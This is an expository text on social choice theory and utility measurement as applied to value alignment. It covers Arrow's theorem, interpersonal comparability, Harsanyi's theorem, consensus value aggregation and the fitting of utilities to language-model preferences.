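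With answers of this kind, the estimated distances depend partly on the training settings. On its own, an answer that one route is better would push the Bradley-Terry difference towards infinity. To prevent overfitting, the researchers replace answers of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9, which gives each such pair a target difference of 2.2. Suppose someone ranks three routes by safety and compares each pair once. The three differences cannot all be 2.2, because the largest is the sum of the other two. The best fit puts neighbouring routes about 1.6 apart, whatever the true distances are.

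The actual functions are more constrained than this, because a route's satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction from its steps. Comparing many overlapping routes can reveal how their steps compare, much as in conjoint measurement. In favourable cases, this could determine the function for safety except for its unit. But comparisons about safety alone cannot determine how a unit of safety relates to a unit of comfort. In these experiments, that relationship depends partly on settings such as the limits on the function's output, which were -1 and 1 for firefighters and -100 and 100 for drivers.

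Some comparisons between groups hold regardless of the units. Suppose one group has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two values and another has 0.25 and 0.75. The first group's ratio of weights is 1 and the second's is 1/3, so the first ratio is three times as large. Tripling R1 changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75 for the first group and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. The ratios are now 1/3 and 1/9, and the first is still three times as large. If the groups share the same satisfaction functions, a researcher can therefore say that one group gives the first value relatively more weight than the other does, even though neither group's weights are meaningful alone.

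### What fitted utilities of language models mean

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to the preferences of 23 language models. Each model had to choose which outcome it preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options. They then fitted Thurstone's model, estimating a mean utility and a variance for every outcome.

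The fit was better for larger language models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These results support an order of outcomes, but a given choice rate does not correspond to one fixed difference in utility, because the variances differ. A rate of 75 per cent means a difference of 0.95 if both standard deviations are 1, but 0.48 if both are 0.5.

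A test with lotteries provides better evidence about distances. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to compare outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible outcomes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. Arbitrarily stretching the scale would keep the order of outcomes but generally break this match, so the result suggests that the more capable models' utilities carry some information about distance.

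The noise in a language model's choices, unlike the noise in a person's, depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In the simplest case, halving the temperature doubles every Bradley-Terry distance. If the model chooses an outcome 75 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it would choose it 90 per cent of the time at 0.5, and the distance would rise from 1.1 to 2.2 without any change in the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures. Changes of zero and unit do not affect a correlation, so this is good evidence that relative distances are stable, but it does not give the absolute distances any meaning.

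When they had no clear preference, some models also tended to pick the option labelled A, or the one labelled B. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this bias into a choice rate of 50 per cent, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a weak preference that the bias overrides would also appear as 50 per cent, so the method may underestimate small distances.

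Mazeika and colleagues also calculate exchange rates between outcomes. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fit a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The researchers then find the amounts of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, the choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. This exchange rate assumes less about the scale than a distance between utilities does, because two amounts with equal utility remain equal under any increasing transformation of the utilities. The rate still depends on the fitted curve if the researchers did not test those exact amounts. If the two goods have different values of a, the rate also changes with the amount. For example, if a is 1 for American lives and 1.2 for Japanese lives, and ten American lives are worth one Japanese life,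 then 100 Japanese lives are worth about 2,500 American lives, a rate of 25 to 1.

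## What comparing people's scores requires

An exchange rate between American and Japanese lives compares outcomes on one language model's scale. But a norm usually affects many people, and scoring it for all of them requires combining numbers from different people's scales. Suppose two agents each score norms n and m by how well each norm serves the agent's own values.

| Norm | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Lower score |
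|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| m | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The sum favours n by 0.7 to 0.6. If we double agent 2's scores, they become 0.2 for n and 0.8 for m, and the sum favours m by 1.0 to 0.8. A council that cares most about whoever does worst could instead compare the lower score for each option, which favours m by 0.2 to 0.1. If we add 0.5 to agent 2's original scores, they become 0.6 for n and 0.9 for m, and this rule then favours n by 0.6 to 0.2.

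Both changes are admissible if each agent has a separate interval scale, so even perfect cardinal measurement of each agent does not determine which norm is better for the two of them together. Determining that also requires *interpersonal comparability*, which means that levels, or differences, on one person's scale have a known relation to those on another's.

### Levels and differences

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as "norm n serves agent 1 better than it serves agent 2", from comparisons of differences, such as "agent 1 gains more from having n instead of m than agent 2 loses".

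Ranking norms by the sum of agents' scores requires only that differences in score be comparable between agents. Agent 1 gains 0.4 from norm n and agent 2 loses 0.3, and adding a constant to either agent's scores changes neither figure. The worst-off rule ranks norms by their lowest score, so it requires only that score levels be comparable between agents. Applying the same order-preserving relabelling to both agents' scores, as one could with grades on a shared ordinal scale, can change which norm has the higher sum but not which has the higher minimum.

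Harsanyi points out that if each agent's scale is cardinal and levels can be compared between agents, differences can be compared too. If two different levels on agent 1's scale match two levels on agent 2's, the gaps between them also match, which fixes the ratio between the agents' units.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, classify these possibilities by the changes of scale that a group rule has to ignore. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, review which rules pass. The table lists the main ones, assuming that the group follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by people's scores for those two.

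| What the data allow | Changes that keep all the information | Rules that remain | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | a separate increasing function for each agent | one agent decides | depends on which agent |
| Cardinal, no comparison | x → ax + b, separate a and b | one agent decides | depends on which agent |
| Comparable differences | x → ax + b, shared a, separate b | sums, with or without weights | n, with equal weights |
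| Comparable levels | one increasing function for everyone | the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest; leximin | m, if the lowest score decides |
| Full comparability | x → ax + b, shared a and b | sums, worst-off rules, sums weighted by rank | depends on the rule |
| Separate ratio scales, positive scores | x → ax, separate a | products, including the Nash product | m, under the Nash product |

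Economists developed this theory for people's welfare, but it also covers alignment scores. In their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note that the numbers need not represent utility and could, for example, be life expectancies. They warn that someone must choose comparable scales before applying the theory, and that other people may reject the choice.

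### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He imposed four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two (*independence*).
- No single person's preference always prevails.

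If there are at least three options, no rule that produces a complete and transitive ranking meets all four.

The proof begins like the earlier argument about safety and fairness on separate ordinal scales. Stretching each person's scale separately can turn any conflict between two groups into any other conflict between the same groups. The names of the options also make no difference under these conditions, so a group that prevails once against everyone else must always prevail against them.

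By unanimity, the camp that contains everybody prevails. Now take any camp that always prevails, split it into two parts, A and B, and consider these rankings, from best to worst:

| Part A | Part B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | z |
| y | z | x |
| z | x | y |

A and B both prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. If the group also ranks y above x, B has prevailed over everyone else, who all prefer x to y. Otherwise, the group ranks x at least as high as y and therefore above z, so A has prevailed over everyone else, who all prefer z to x. Either way, a smaller camp has prevailed, and repeating the argument with that camp eventually leaves one person who prevails whenever everyone else disagrees with her.

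She also prevails when some of the others agree with her. Suppose she prefers x to y and ranks a third option, z, between them, while everyone else ranks z above both. The group ranks x above z because she prevails when everyone else disagrees with her, and it ranks z above y because everyone does. It must therefore rank x above y, whatever the others think of those two, which makes her a dictator.

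Measuring strength of preference doesn't help if each person has a separate interval scale, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. An interval scale contains more information than a ranking only when there are at least three options, since it takes three scores to compare one gap with another. Independence restricts the rule to two scores per person. Blackorby and Bossert show that changing the unit and zero can then transform the scores in any way that an increasing function can. For example, multiplying agent 2's scores of 0.1 and 0.4 by 3 and subtracting 0.3 turns them into 0 and 0.9. The interval scales therefore give the rule no more information than rankings would.

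Many social choice theorists now say that giving up independence is an alternative to comparing people. The *Borda count*, for instance, gives an option one point for each option that a person ranks below it, and sums the points across people. It violates independence because the points for x and y also depend on where people rank other options. Baccelli (2022) replies in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that such rules also compare people, though not always by their welfare. The Borda count treats one step in agent 1's ranking as equal to one step in agent 2's. An alignment score that drops independence therefore still compares people, but readers are less likely to notice the comparison.

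### When a sum is the only rule left

Suppose differences in scores can be compared between agents but levels cannot. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking options by the unweighted sum of their scores is then the only rule that satisfies independence, treats all agents alike, and counts any change that helps someone and hurts nobody as an improvement. If the rule need not treat agents alike, weighted sums are possible too.

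Their proof shows that two options with the same total must tie. Take a third norm, k, which scores 0.2 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, so its total of 0.7 equals n's. Because the rule treats agents alike, swapping the two agents' scores within one option leaves it equally good. We can therefore sort each option's scores from low to high:

n = (0.1, 0.6)

k = (0.2, 0.5).

Each agent's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting a constant from one position in both options cannot affect their ranking. If we subtract 0.1 from the first position and 0.5 from the second, we get

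n = (0, 0.1)

k = (0.1, 0).

After another sort, n and k are identical, so they tie. Norm k is better than m for agent 2 and equally good for agent 1, so k beats m, and therefore n does too. The same steps work for any number of agents.

Comparing differences one pair at a time may still not be enough for a sum. Kevin Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) gives an example in which a change benefits person 1 and hurts persons 2 and 3. Person 1 gains more than person 2 loses, and person 2 loses more than person 3 does. We cannot tell from this whether person 1 gains more than the other two lose together. To find out, we need another option that would hurt person 2 further by exactly as much as the change hurts person 3. Person 2's total loss then equals the joint loss of persons 2 and 3, and we can compare it with person 1's gain. A sum over many people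 therefore requires enough options to build a common unit.

### When only the worst-off person counts

If levels are comparable but differences are not, the permitted rules are much more extreme. Roberts proved in 1980 that the group's score for an option must then be the level of a single person, chosen by name, rank or both. The reason is simple if small changes in people's scores never make the group's ranking jump. Some option that gives everyone the same level c is then as good as norm n, which the two agents score at 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose c were strictly between these scores, say 0.3. We could relabel 0.3 as 0.4 for both agents without changing 0.1 or 0.6. Norm n would then be as good as 0.3 for everyone and also as good as 0.4 for everyone, which contradicts unanimity. So c must be one of the agents' own levels. If the rule must treat agents alike, it can choose that agent only by rank,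 just as a rule for grades on a shared ordinal scale must pick a fixed position.

d'Aspremont and Gevers arrive at leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and moves up the ranks to break ties. They drop the requirement about jumps and require instead that people who are indifferent between two options have no influence on how the group ranks them. Now suppose that only two people disagree about x and y, and that one of them is worse off than the other under both options. Relabelling can turn their four scores into any other four in the same order. So either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind, or the better-off person does. A minimal condition of equity excludes the second possibility, and leximin follows.

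Norms n and m fit this pattern if we swap the agents' scores under m. One agent then scores 0.1 under n and 0.2 under m, while the other scores 0.6 under n and 0.4 under m. The worse-off agent prefers m, so m ranks above n.

The same reasoning lets the worst-off person overrule any number of others. Raising her score from 0.10 to 0.11 would justify cutting a thousand other people's scores from 0.9 to 0.2. We could make the change in a thousand steps, each of which raises her score slightly and cuts one other person's from 0.9 to 0.2, and every step is an improvement under leximin. Some people accept this as a principle of justice. But a researcher who has only comparable levels has to follow it whether or not she believes in it, because she can't tell from the data that the worst-off person's gain is small and the others' losses are large.

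### Compromises between the average and the worst off

Full comparability allows compromises, such as giving weight w to the worse-off agent's score and 1 − w to the better-off agent's. Norm n then scores 0.6 − 0.5w and norm m scores 0.4 − 0.2w, so n ranks higher when w is below 2/3, they tie at 2/3, and m ranks higher above it.

Even these rules are restricted. In Roberts's example, a group considers scores of 8 and 14 as good as 10 and 10. Because the unit and zero are arbitrary, it must also consider 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, as good as 10 and 10. It cannot treat small inequalities as harmless while penalizing large ones much more per point. Nor can it give extra priority to the worst off when everyone is in poverty, because adding the same amount to every score loses none of the information in the scales.

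Weighting by rank also lets people who are indifferent between two norms affect which one wins. Suppose a third agent joins, and the weights are 3 for the lowest score, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the highest. Then n wins by 2.5 to 2.4 if she scores both norms at 1, but m wins by 1.6 to 1.5 if she scores both at 0.3. Blackorby and Bossert report that leximin and the sum are essentially the only rules that prevent such influence in groups of three or more, meet a minimum requirement of equity and treat people alike, apart from variations in how the sum breaks ties.

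### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's scores. It ranks m above n, because m gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and n gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Agent 1's score is three times as high under n as under m, but agent 2's is four times as high under m as under n. As with products of value scores, changing a unit cannot reverse the order, because the order depends on proportional changes, which have no unit. Baccelli uses rules of this kind to show that Arrow's conditions can hold together even when each person has a separate scale, as long as all scores are positive and on ratio scales.

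Moving the zero point of one agent's scale can still reverse the order. Adding 0.5 to agent 2's scores changes the products to 0.36 and 0.18, so n ranks higher.

A shared zero can help even without ratio scales. Suppose 0 means, for everyone, that a norm neither serves nor harms their values. We could then rank norms by how many people score them above 0 and let one named person break ties. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when people's scales are otherwise ordinal and separate, as long as relabelling never moves a score across 0. But it doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses, and the choice of tie-breaker is arbitrary.

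### Whether anyone can make these comparisons

The theorems establish what follows if people's scores are comparable, but whether they are is a separate dispute. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection gives nobody access to another person's mind: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." William Stanley Jevons had earlier suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it were more sensitive to everything by the same factor, we would never find out, because both minds would make the same choices.

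Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. His method is to imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and history as well as their circumstances. He writes the utility of person i in position A as

U(A) = V(A, R),

where R lists the psychological characteristics that make i's utility function differ from other people's. Because R accounts for all such differences, the function V is the same for everyone. Our knowledge of V is poor, and Harsanyi expects mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He admits that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves. But a judgment that could be wrong is still meaningful. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*,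 likewise treats the problem as one of limited knowledge, not of impossibility.

That answers the claim that comparisons make no sense, but it does not solve Jevons's problem. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, Christian List (2002) examines how much the evidence could settle. If we know only how people rank options, each person's scale is ordinal and cannot be compared with anyone else's. If we also know how they rank gambles, each scale is cardinal but still cannot be compared with the others. List then supposes that we can also observe facial expressions or brain activity. We could still multiply one person's utility by ten, assume that each unit has a tenth of the observable effect, and fit the evidence equally well.

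Harsanyi thought that such hidden differences were an unwarranted hypothesis, ruled out by good scientific method. A sceptic can answer that there is no scientific reason to assume equality either. List compares the problem with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that all the evidence about how people speak fits several conflicting translations, yet people still translate, because they use conventions and simplicity to choose between them. List thinks interpersonal comparisons are possible in the same way, although the evidence alone does not determine them.

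One of List's proposals suits the town's consultant well. She could pick two reference states, such as a street where traffic kills someone every year and a street with no injuries, and stipulate that each has the same worth for everyone. Suppose agent 1 scores these at -1 and 1, and agent 2, who avoids strong answers, scores them at -0.5 and 0.5. If the consultant rescales both agents' scores so that the reference states are at 0 and 1, agent 1's scores for n and m become 0.8 and 0.6, and agent 2's become 0.6 and 0.9. Option m now has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. When each agent's scale is cardinal, two such reference states are enough for full comparability.

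The stipulation is a moral judgment that residents could reject. Someone who crosses the street every day with small children may have more at stake in its safety than someone who rarely leaves home. But the consultant can state the stipulation in one sentence, which gives residents something definite to dispute.

### What Harsanyi's theorem about gambles adds

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, also derived a sum without starting from comparisons between people. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities u1 and u2, and the council's own ranking of gambles satisfies the same conditions. Suppose also that the council is indifferent whenever both agents are. Then the council's utility must have the form

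W = w1u1 + w2u2 + c,

where w1, w2 and c are constants.

If two lotteries give each agent the same expected utility, both agents are indifferent between them, and so is the council. The council's utility can therefore depend only on the two agents' expected utilities. An even chance of x and y gives each agent, and the council, an expected utility halfway between their utilities for x and y. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages, so the council's utility must be a linear function of u1 and u2. If the council also prefers whatever helps one agent and hurts neither, the weights on u1 and u2 are both positive.

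The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights. As with weights on values, a change of weight can offset a change of unit, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has compared the agents' units. If the earlier scores are treated as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, n wins when w2 is less than 4/3 of w1, and m wins when it is more. Harsanyi argued that whether such weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about people is available. His theorem therefore supports adding utilities, but choosing between n and m still requires a comparison between the agents that the theorem does not provide.

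Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected this, but the objection is persuasive when two agents differ mainly in how much they dislike risk. A council's ranking of gambles may also violate the theorem's conditions. Suppose the council can afford only one safe crossing and considers the north and south of the town equally good places for it. It may prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both neighbourhoods a chance. The conditions forbid this preference, since a gamble between two equally good options can be no better than either.

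### Settling some choices with rough comparisons

A council doesn't need to know exactly how units on one person's scale compare with units on another's. In Sen's example, the Emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If one person gains 1 and a thousand people each lose 0.1, the total loss is 100. The change could be an improvement only if the gainer's unit were worth more than 100 of the others', and we can be confident that it isn't.

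Under what Sen called *partial comparability*, the researcher sets limits on how far people's units can differ and recommends an option only if it has the highest sum for every choice of units within those limits. This resembles testing every set of weights that respects a ranking of values. Suppose agent 1 gains 0.4 from n, agent 2 loses 0.3, and the council is sure that neither agent's unit is worth more than 1.25 times the other's. In agent 1's units, agent 2 loses at most 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, which is less than 0.4, so n has the higher sum. If one unit could be worth up to twice the other, agent 2's loss could be as high as 0.6, and the council could not rank the two norms.

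Wider limits on the ratio between people's stakes leave more pairs of options unranked. Without any limits, options can be ranked only when preferences are unanimous. Setting limits seems the most honest approach for many public decisions, because people often agree that one person's stake is not a hundred times another's even when they cannot agree on a precise ratio.

### The average over agents in alignment formulas

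Sierra and colleagues define a group's preference between two states as the arithmetic mean of its members' preferences. They find this convenient because averaging over values and then over agents gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. If agents combine their own values in different ways, the order can change the result.

The mean ranks norms in the same order as the sum, so it also requires differences in score to be comparable between people. When each agent's preferences are differences in satisfaction, the agents' separate zero points cancel out, but their units do not. If the scores for n and m are degrees of alignment, n has the higher mean, 0.35 to 0.30, but m would have the higher mean if agent 2's unit were more than a third larger than agent 1's. Averaging over thousands of people does not remove the problem. If people who favour m tend to give more cautious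 scores, their scores will understate support for m however many of them there are.

Replacing the mean with the minimum gives priority to the agent who gains least, because a degree of alignment measures improvement from the present state. Suppose a norm leaves a contented resident at 0.9 and raises a struggling one from 0.1 to 0.2. The contented resident has the lower degree, 0, so a council using the minimum would try to help her first. To protect the worst off, the council has to compare levels of satisfaction instead.

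Limiting scores to the range from -1 to 1 doesn't make them comparable between people either, because people can still mean different things by the same number. When we doubled agent 2's scores from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, they stayed within the range, but the higher sum changed from n's to m's.

A designer could go further and require each agent to give -1 to their worst state and 1 to their best. This fixes the units, but only by assuming that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone. One resident's worst state may be a little more noise at night, while another's may be a street too dangerous to cross to see a doctor. Both would score their worst state -1, and moving either resident from worst to best would add 2 to the total.

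This rule may still be a fair way to share influence, like giving each voter one vote however much she cares about the election. List reports a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks that if utility means only how far a person's preferences are satisfied, we are justified in giving everyone's top preference the same score and everyone's bottom preference the same score. But he also holds that this isn't the morally relevant kind of utility that utilitarian welfare economics needs. A designer who shares influence this way can say that the average gives each agent's range of preferences equal weight, but not that the norm with the higher average does people more good.

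## Building one value system from many people's

An average over agents combines people's scores after each person has scored a norm. A council can instead merge residents' value systems into one and then score every norm against the result. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general method for this, and *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended it and applied it to two surveys. The method finds the value system closest to everyone's, so the result depends on how researchers turn answers into numbers and measure closeness.

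### From points to a ranking

Lera-Leri and colleagues derived 795 individual value systems from a Dutch energy consultation in which people divided 100 points among six policies. They used Siebert's estimation method, which uses both the points and people's written reasons. In their example, a participant gives the policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. A 1 in the table means that a value counts as relevant to a policy for that participant.

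| Value | Policy 1 (30) | Policy 2 (40) | Policy 3 (10) | Policy 4 (20) | Policy 5 (0) | Policy 6 (0) | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

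Each score is the sum of the points for the relevant policies, so nature gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Ranked by score, cost-effectiveness is first, nature is second, leadership and cooperation are tied for third, and self-determination is last. If the participant's reasons mention cooperation but not leadership, the method breaks the tie in favour of cooperation.

The scoring also assumes that a policy's points count in full for every relevant value, so the participant's 100 points produce scores that total 420. Policies 1 and 2, which received 70 points, are relevant to all five values, so the ranking depends only on the other 30. If she had given 20 of those points to policy 3 and 10 to policy 4, leadership and cooperation would have scored 90 each and nature 80, which would have reversed their order.

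Keeping only the order discards the gaps between the scores, which is sensible when the scores are this rough. The tie-break then adds information from the written reasons, although a participant might leave out a value because it seemed too obvious to mention. The last step combines people's rank positions as numbers, which puts gaps back in. Cooperation ranks one position above leadership, just as cost-effectiveness ranks one position above nature, even though cooperation and leadership had the same score.

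### Finding the closest ranking

For a single value, let r1 to rn be the positions that n people give it. The consensus position c is the number that minimises

(|r1 − c|^p + … + |rn − c|^p)^(1/p).

The researcher chooses p, and a higher p gives large disagreements more influence. At p = ∞, only the largest disagreement counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

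Suppose five residents put fairness in positions 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5. At p = 1 the consensus is the median, 2, because moving it in either direction would take it further from more residents than it would bring it closer to. At p = 2 the consensus is the mean, 2.2, and at p = ∞ it is the midpoint between the two extremes, 3.

| | Median (p = 1) | Mean (p = 2) | Midpoint (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus for 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
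| Total distance from the five residents | 5 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Largest distance from any resident | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Consensus if we recode position 5 as 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Position 5 only means "last", so replacing 5 with 9 would represent the same ranking. This change does not affect the median, but it moves the mean from 2.2 to 3 and the midpoint from 3 to 5. Researchers who use any p above 1 therefore assume that the steps between positions have known sizes.

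The median has a different weakness. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe p = 1 as the optimum "from the point of view of the majority", but medians taken one value at a time can contradict a majority. Suppose three residents rank safety 1st, 3rd and 5th, and fairness 2nd, 4th and 1st, respectively. Two of the three rank safety above fairness, yet fairness has the better median rank (2 rather than 3).

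For the Dutch data, the method gives these consensus positions:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus is a five-way tie because a value gets a midpoint of 3 whenever one person ranks it first and another ranks it last, regardless of how the other 793 people rank it. When p goes from 1 to ∞, the largest distance between a person's position for a value and the consensus position falls from 3 to 2, but the average distance rises by 8 per cent.

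Lera-Leri and colleagues also combine people's views of which values are relevant to which policies. At p = 2, the consensus is the mean, which here is the share of people for whom a value is relevant to a policy, such as 45.2 per cent for leadership and the policy that puts the municipality in charge. No share exceeds half, so at p = 1 every entry is 0, meaning that no value is relevant to any policy. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5. The council can learn what the participants thought only from the mean, because the mean of a set of zeros and ones is a proportion. Calculating it requires no assumption about the spacing of ranks.

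### When a share of citizens becomes a degree of preference

The second case study compares two values, religiosity and permissiveness, across 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey programme. Lera-Leri and colleagues give each country a degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference. They set this number equal to the share of citizens who call religion important in their lives, which is 0.94 in Georgia and 0.22 in Czechia.

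The survey question does not mention permissiveness, and people may consider both values important. The share measures a preference between the two only if everyone who calls religion important ranks it above permissiveness and everyone else ranks it below. Under that assumption, 0.94 is the probability that a randomly chosen Georgian prefers religiosity, but it does not measure how strongly Georgians prefer it. A country would get 0.6 if 60 per cent mildly favoured religiosity and 40 per cent passionately opposed it, or if the strengths were reversed.

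| Consensus preference for religiosity | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries count equally | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Countries count by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the consensus favours permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2 and religiosity from p = 3. The figure of 0.495 estimates the share of people across all 34 countries who call religion important. The egalitarian figure is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, (0.94 + 0.22)/2 = 0.58. Neither the other 32 countries nor population affects it.

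That midpoint also depends on treating equal differences in shares as equal differences in preference. We could instead convert the shares into distances with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives 2.75 for Georgia and -1.27 for Czechia. Their midpoint is 0.74, which converts back to a share of 0.68 instead of 0.58. We have no reason from the survey to prefer either figure.

The other half of each country's value system has a similar problem. Lera-Leri and colleagues score from -1 to 1 how far an action, such as divorce, promotes a value. For religiosity, they take this score from religious citizens' opinions of the action. Denmark's score of 0.53 for divorce therefore shows that religious Danes tend to accept divorce, not that divorce promotes religiosity.

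### Small disagreements and high welfare

Despite the name "utilitarian", minimising the total distance from people's value systems does not always maximise their total welfare. It does if everyone loses the same amount of welfare for each unit of distance. Suppose three residents want safety to have a weight of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The median, 0.2, minimises the total distance. But the third resident crosses the main street with small children every day, and she loses 10 units of welfare for each 0.1 of distance, while the others lose 1 unit each. The three of them lose 70 units in total at a weight of 0.2 and 14 at a weight of 0.9.

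Distance between weights is also a poor guide to whether the outcome changes. In the earlier choice between A = (0.9, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 1), A wins whenever the weight on v1 is above about 0.53. Lowering the consensus weight on v1 from 0.95 to 0.55 therefore leaves A the winner, but lowering it further to 0.50 makes B win.

The egalitarian version (p = ∞) minimises the largest disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues link to Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. But the person whose values are furthest from the consensus may be rich, safe and content. She may also be exaggerating, since anyone at the edge of the group can pull the consensus towards their own view by reporting a more extreme one.

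Which values of p count as moderate also depends on the data. The consensus is about equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results when p is near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot these distances before choosing p.

### Putting people on the same scale

If people have rated options on separate interval scales, a researcher can equalise some feature of their ratings before averaging them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare ways of doing this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They focus mainly on moral uncertainty, where someone unsure which moral theory is right weights each theory by her confidence in it. The theories correspond to the residents, and each has its own scale for rating the options.

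**Equal range** gives everyone the same distance between their worst and best options, so nobody can have more influence over a single choice than anyone else. It misleads when some people use only the ends of the scale. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Her family's lives are a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so she should not lie, even though she has only 1 per cent confidence in the theory that forbids it.

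Residents can differ in the same way. Suppose one resident rates five plans at 0 and five at 1, and another rates one plan at 0, one at 1, four at 0.45 and four at 0.55. Both use the full range, but when they disagree about which of two plans is better, the first resident's ratings of those plans usually differ by 1 and the second's by 0.1.

**Equal variance**, the method Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, divides each resident's ratings by their standard deviation. The standard deviations for these two residents are 0.5 and 0.23, so the typical gaps become 2 and 0.44. The first resident still has more influence in most conflicts, but her advantage is less than half what it was.

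The argument for variance starts from someone who rates every plan the same and so has no influence on the choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's influence by how far her ratings x1 to xn are from the nearest set of equal ratings. That set gives every plan her mean rating m, and the distance is

√[(x1 − m)² + … + (xn − m)²],

which is √n times the standard deviation. If everyone rates the same plans, equal influence in this sense means equal variance.

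This argument uses straight-line distance, which is p = 2 in the family of distances above. With p = ∞, the nearest set of equal ratings is at the midpoint of the person's range, and the same argument supports equalising the range. With p = 1, it is at the person's median, and the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance is not obviously correct. They also argue from voting power that only equal variance ensures that a tiny increase in any theory's weight improves the expected decision by the same amount, by that theory's measure.

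Scaling each person's ratings to equal variance gives misleading results when the list of options is arbitrary. Suppose one resident rates plans A and B at 1 and 0, and another rates them at 0 and 1, so the plans tie. Someone then proposes plan C, which the first resident rates at 0.5 and the second at 0. The standard deviations of the two residents' ratings become 0.41 and 0.47. After each rating is divided by its resident's standard deviation, A beats B by 2.45 to 2.12, even though C comes last. If the ratings were scaled to equal ranges instead, A and B would still tie.

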